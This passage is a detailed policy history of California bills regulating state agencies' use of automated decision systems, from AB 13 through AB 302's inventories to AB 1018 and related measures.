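On 3 September 2021 CalChamber reported that AB 13 "will be a two year bill", meaning that the Legislature had set it aside for the year but could take it up again in 2022. CalChamber credited its own and its allies' opposition with stopping AB 13 and two other privacy bills in the Senate. The other two had stalled for the year on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, which holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides, often without explanation, which to release. CalChamber did not say that AB 13 was on that file.

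AB 13 stalled in the Senate after the Judiciary Committee approved it and before any vote by the full chamber. It was probably waiting for the Appropriations Committee, because Senate staff had marked it as having costs to the state. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the bill's versions, shows an amendment on 15 July 2021 and no other until 2 August 2022. CalChamber may be right to claim credit, but it was on the winning side, and the coalition had opposed the bill just as firmly when it lost every earlier vote.

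In August 2022, an amendment removed everything about automated decisions from AB 13. Californians call this a "gut and amend", in which legislators replace the contents of a bill that is already partway through the Legislature. Assemblymember Chris Holden became the bill's author, and the new text gave the California Victim Compensation Board (CalVCB) $2,497,600 to pay three people for wrongful convictions. CalVCB's *November 2022 Board Meeting Materials* (2022) explain that these were the last such claims to need the Legislature's approval, because the board could now pay them directly. The governor signed the bill on 2 September 2022, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) records, and it became Chapter 230 of that year's statutes.

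AB 13 is listed as having passed, but the version that passed was about compensation payments. The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *2021-2022 Legislative Bill Summary* still puts Chau's name and the old title, "Public contracts: automated decision systems", above a description of those payments. It also lists the Assembly's 52–16 vote on the software bill next to its 71–0 vote on the payments.

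Chau had left the Assembly by the time Holden took over the bill. He was still its author when CalChamber announced the delay in 2021, so his departure does not explain why it stalled that year. His departure could have mattered in 2022, when someone had to revive the bill, but there is no official explanation of why nobody did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), a staff analysis of a later bill, says only that AB 13 was "eventually gutted and amended to address a different topic". There is no sign that Holden opposed the original bill. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *California Victim Compensation Board* show that he voted for it twice, in the Appropriations Committee and on the Assembly floor.

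## What happened to the later California bills?

In 2023 Greenlining sponsored Assembly Bill 302, a much smaller bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward that became law. It kept AB 13's inventory of high-risk systems but left out the rules for bidders. Another Democrat, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, tried and failed three times to pass a broader law covering private companies as well as government.

### What AB 302 kept from AB 13

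The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the Department of Technology to list every high-risk system that a state agency is using, developing, buying or considering. The June 2021 version of AB 13 imposed nearly the same duty but did not specify what the inventory had to record. Under AB 302, each entry must describe the decisions the system can make or support, its benefits, the alternatives, any research on how well it works and the kinds of personal data it uses. It must also describe the measures in place, "if any", against errors, bias and security breaches. The Department had to finish the first inventory by 1 September 2024 and must report to two legislative committees every year until 2029.

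AB 302 places no requirements on companies bidding for state contracts. It doesn't require anyone to write an impact assessment before a purchase or test a system for bias, and an agency with no safeguards can just report that it has none. The law sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a system out of the inventory.

The law's definition of an automated decision system resembles the narrow one of July 2021 and keeps the word "discretionary", but it covers only processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. These six areas are only examples, and staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected the law to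 also cover systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits. The courts, the Legislature, the University of California and local governments do not have to report.

Ward told the committee that his bill would require the Department to establish guidelines for identifying high-risk systems, as AB 13 would have done. The law does not require such guidelines, so each agency has had to interpret the definition for itself.

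The Assembly passed AB 302 79 to 0, and the Senate committee's analysis lists ten supporters and no known opponents. The business groups that had fought AB 13 probably didn't oppose the new bill because it imposed no requirements on companies. The narrower definition is unlikely to be the main reason, since CalChamber had rejected similar wording in 2021. Greenlining made much the same argument as before, again citing Michigan and Arkansas and adding that a federal tax algorithm was three times as likely to select Black Americans for audit as other taxpayers.

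### The first inventory found nothing

The Department carried out the first inventory by email. It sent the definition and a form to technology officers at 204 agencies and reminded them every week. In its January 2025 report, the California Department of Technology (2025) counted 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

This was hard to believe, because Ward had told legislators in 2023 that agencies were using automated systems to detect unemployment fraud and help make welfare decisions. CalMatters named two obvious omissions: COMPAS, which the prisons department uses to assess inmates, and the fraud-detection software of the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. Jonathan Porat, the Department of Technology's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves. Even when his department knew of a contract,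 he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

Between Christmas and New Year 2020, about three weeks after Chau introduced AB 13, California's employment department used Thomson Reuters tools to give applicants fraud scores and paused benefits for 1.1 million people. According to CalMatters, a state analysis later confirmed that some 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The other 500,000 were not necessarily fraudulent, because the analysis may have been unable to confirm them.

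This episode affected far more people than Michigan's, although a paused payment is less serious than a fraud accusation with a heavy fine. It would have given AB 13's supporters a Californian example. In 2025 the employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying the information could help criminals. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity replied that most Californians would think losing unemployment benefits at Christmas was a real risk to someone's livelihood.

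### The second inventory found six systems in use

The Department published its second inventory in June 2026. It surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because it counted the California State University as one agency instead of campus by campus. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use:

| System | Agency | Use | What the agency reported about errors and bias |
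|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisons department | Scores a prisoner's needs, based partly on a 74-question interview, to plan rehabilitation | Outside researchers periodically validate it; staff can override the score |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prisons department | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | University of California, Irvine, revalidated the scoring program |
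| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Prisons department | Recommends penalties for parole violations, and whether to end someone's parole | Agents can override it but must give reasons |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams | Students can appeal; no bias audit listed |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment | Outside studies found false positives; staff review flagged work before any discipline |
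| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Employment Development Department | Ranks unemployment claims as high, medium or low risk | Internal reviews; staff check all its output |

The inventory also includes a program in development that uses an OpenAI model to assess whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children. Another entry describes a customised chatbot that one university campus built and trialled to help screen job applications, then dropped in October 2025.

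Some of the entries contain the kind of information Le wanted the public to have. The static risk assessment uses age, gender and criminal record to give each person a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 bars someone from the prisons' community re-entry programmes and leads to closer supervision on parole. The prisons department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. That may correct a wrong conviction, but it doesn't let the person challenge the formula. The formula predicts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, as the Oakland study of PredPol showed.

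According to the university's entry on Turnitin, outside studies found false positives, "especially with non-native English writing". This points to a possible disparate impact, but the entry gives no figures for the university's own students.

The entries on bias are generally weak. In support of AB 302, Senate staff had cited a 2016 ProPublica study of COMPAS risk scores in Florida, which found Black defendants 77% more likely to be rated a higher risk for future violent crime. California's prisons use COMPAS for a different purpose, to choose rehabilitation programmes, but the prisons department's entry does not compare its scores by race. The employment department wrote that it would investigate "if any biases were detected", but did not say whether it had looked for any. Its entry also does not mention the 2020 pauses.

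### What changed between the two inventories?

In KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the Department attributes the longer list to a more thorough evaluation of agencies' answers, including meetings with them. The Department's own report describes interviews only with agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Those interviews could confirm a system or remove it from the list, but could not find one that an agency had left out, so they do not explain why the prisons and employment departments changed their answers. Press coverage of the empty first inventory may have had more to do with the change.

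After the interviews, six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the Department agreed with each decision. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. Two supported traffic research, and another was a cybersecurity tool. But the state's health planning agency withdrew its funding portal partly because the portal determined eligibility without machine learning, statistics or data analytics. By that reasoning, an agency could also leave out a benefits program that applies fixed rules, like the faulty CalWIN system.

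Agencies still classified their own systems, and their answers have been inconsistent. In 2025 the prisons department was asked what AB 1018, a later bill with almost the same definition, would cost it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) records that the department said it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems, then named COMPAS and the static risk assessment among its tools. Less than a year later, the inventory listed both as high-risk systems.

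The Department has also questioned whether the law covers tax systems, noting in its report that they are outside the six areas AB 302 names. The inventory includes unemployment benefits and cannabis licensing, although they are outside those areas too. If tax agencies decide that the law doesn't cover their systems, the state could leave out of the inventory a Californian version of the tax algorithm that Greenlining had used to argue for the bill.

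### Do transparency laws fail?

In July 2026 Victoria Copeland, a UCLA researcher, and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law's privacy centre argued that AB 302 could never have worked. In their CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use*, they object that the law relies on agencies to self-report, that nobody checks the answers, and that false answers carry no consequences. When they requested the data behind the first inventory, they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

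Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that the second inventory also omits. One is an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other predicts which patients in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, are at risk or using too few services. The home-care example is especially troubling because it resembles the Arkansas case that Greenlining had used since 2021. The agencies responsible might argue that these systems fall outside the definition, but the inventory does not record why an agency answered "no", so nobody outside government can assess that argument.

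Copeland and Glaberson also cite New York, where the police department has described its surveillance tools vaguely despite a disclosure law. They argue that disclosure laws in other cities let the police present their technology in a favourable light. Their broadest objection is that transparency laws start from the premise that agencies may use these systems, then create a bureaucracy that makes their use seem normal.

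The second inventory supports the complaint about self-reporting, but it also shows the law can produce useful information. The public now knows that the employment department uses the fraud detector, which the department had refused to confirm a year earlier, and that a single score can keep a prisoner out of a re-entry programme. Outside checks and penalties would address much of the criticism while preserving transparency.

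The argument about normalisation is harder to test. COMPAS had been in use for at least a decade before the inventory listed it, so AB 302 did not introduce it. But there is no sign that any agency has stopped using a system because of the inventory. Le had wanted risk assessments and tests for disparate impact as well as an inventory, but AB 302 provided only the inventory. Copeland and Glaberson's criticism will remain strong as long as the other measures are missing.

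### Three attempts at a broader law

Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 of 2023 would have banned the use of automated tools that contribute to unjustified discrimination in important decisions. Organisations using automated tools for such decisions would have had to assess the tools' impact and notify the people affected. The bill stalled on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file.

Her AB 2930 of 2024, which also did not become law, would have required state agencies and others to assess the risks of algorithms used for "consequential decisions". Legislative staff estimated that the bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. These estimates seemed to conflict with the first inventory, which implied that the state had nothing to assess. "There's no way those two things can be true," an anonymous source familiar with the estimates told CalMatters.

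The estimates for Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018 of 2025, suggest a partial explanation. They included costs for counties, courts and University of California hospitals, none of which AB 302 covers. The State Water Board feared that AB 1018 might cover Excel workbooks. But California's health and human services agency expected costs of up to tens of millions of dollars a year across its 12 departments, although none of those departments has a system in either inventory. The agency expected to use more such systems in future, which may account for some of the difference. It also oversees the home-care and Medi-Cal programmes that Copeland and Glaberson say use unreported systems.

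AB 1018 was the most ambitious of the three bills. Its September 2025 version would have required developers to carry out an impact assessment before releasing a system and every year afterwards, and it provided for outside audits. Companies and public agencies using the system would have had to tell people about it before and after a decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Courts could have imposed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

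The Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018, and the Greenlining Institute supported it. Greenlining's *Comment Letter || AB 1018, The Automated Decisions Safety Act* praised the bill's testing for bias and its rights to an explanation and an appeal, and cited mortgage algorithms that reject Black applicants more often than white ones. The bill's definition of an automated decision system closely followed AB 302's, so business groups had been right to suspect in 2021 that a definition written for state agencies might later be applied to private companies.

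The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it. On 12 September, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office announced in its *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) a pause until the following year for more talks with interested groups and the governor's office. The news site LAist reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents.

When Bauer-Kahan revived the bill on 21 August 2026, she removed the impact assessments and the audits. Developers would mainly have had to supply instructions and technical information to their customers. People would still have received notice that a system was involved, but they would have had a right to a detailed explanation or an appeal only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refused loan or a lost job. As with AB 13, removing the main duties did not win over the opponents. OCBC, an Orange County business group, called the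 changes "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed (*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated*, 2026). A coalition led by CalChamber (2026) still objected to the cost of notices, corrections and appeals, and wanted only the Attorney General to be able to enforce the law.

After more amendments on 28 August, the bill was ready for a Senate vote on 30 August, but the session ended the next day without one. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) has no entry for AB 1018 among the actions of 31 August and 1 September. On 1 December, CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a legislative tracker, still listed the last action as 30 August. Bills cannot carry over from one two-year session to the next, so anyone who wants to revive AB 1018 will have to introduce a new bill.

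### Purchasing rules and the privacy agency

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 420 of 2025 came closer to AB 13's original approach because it would have added a section on automated systems to the state's public contracting law. By June 2026, the California Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 420* (2026) would have replaced the bill's contents with a property-tax measure. It is unclear whether Greenlining took a position on the original bill.

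SB 1248 of 2026 dealt with the use of these systems rather than their purchase. According to the California Legislature's staff analysis, *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)*, it would have barred agencies from denying someone a service solely because of an automated result. Several public-sector unions opposed it, and KPBS reports that it died in the appropriations process. Alajaji (2026) confirms in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* that Newsom did sign SB 947, a union-sponsored bill on automated decisions at work.

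Private businesses also face rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025, which do not apply to state agencies. A business that lets automated technology replace human judgement in decisions about matters such as loans, housing or jobs must tell people beforehand and explain its decision on request. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Le served on the board subcommittee that drafted an early version of the rules in 2023.
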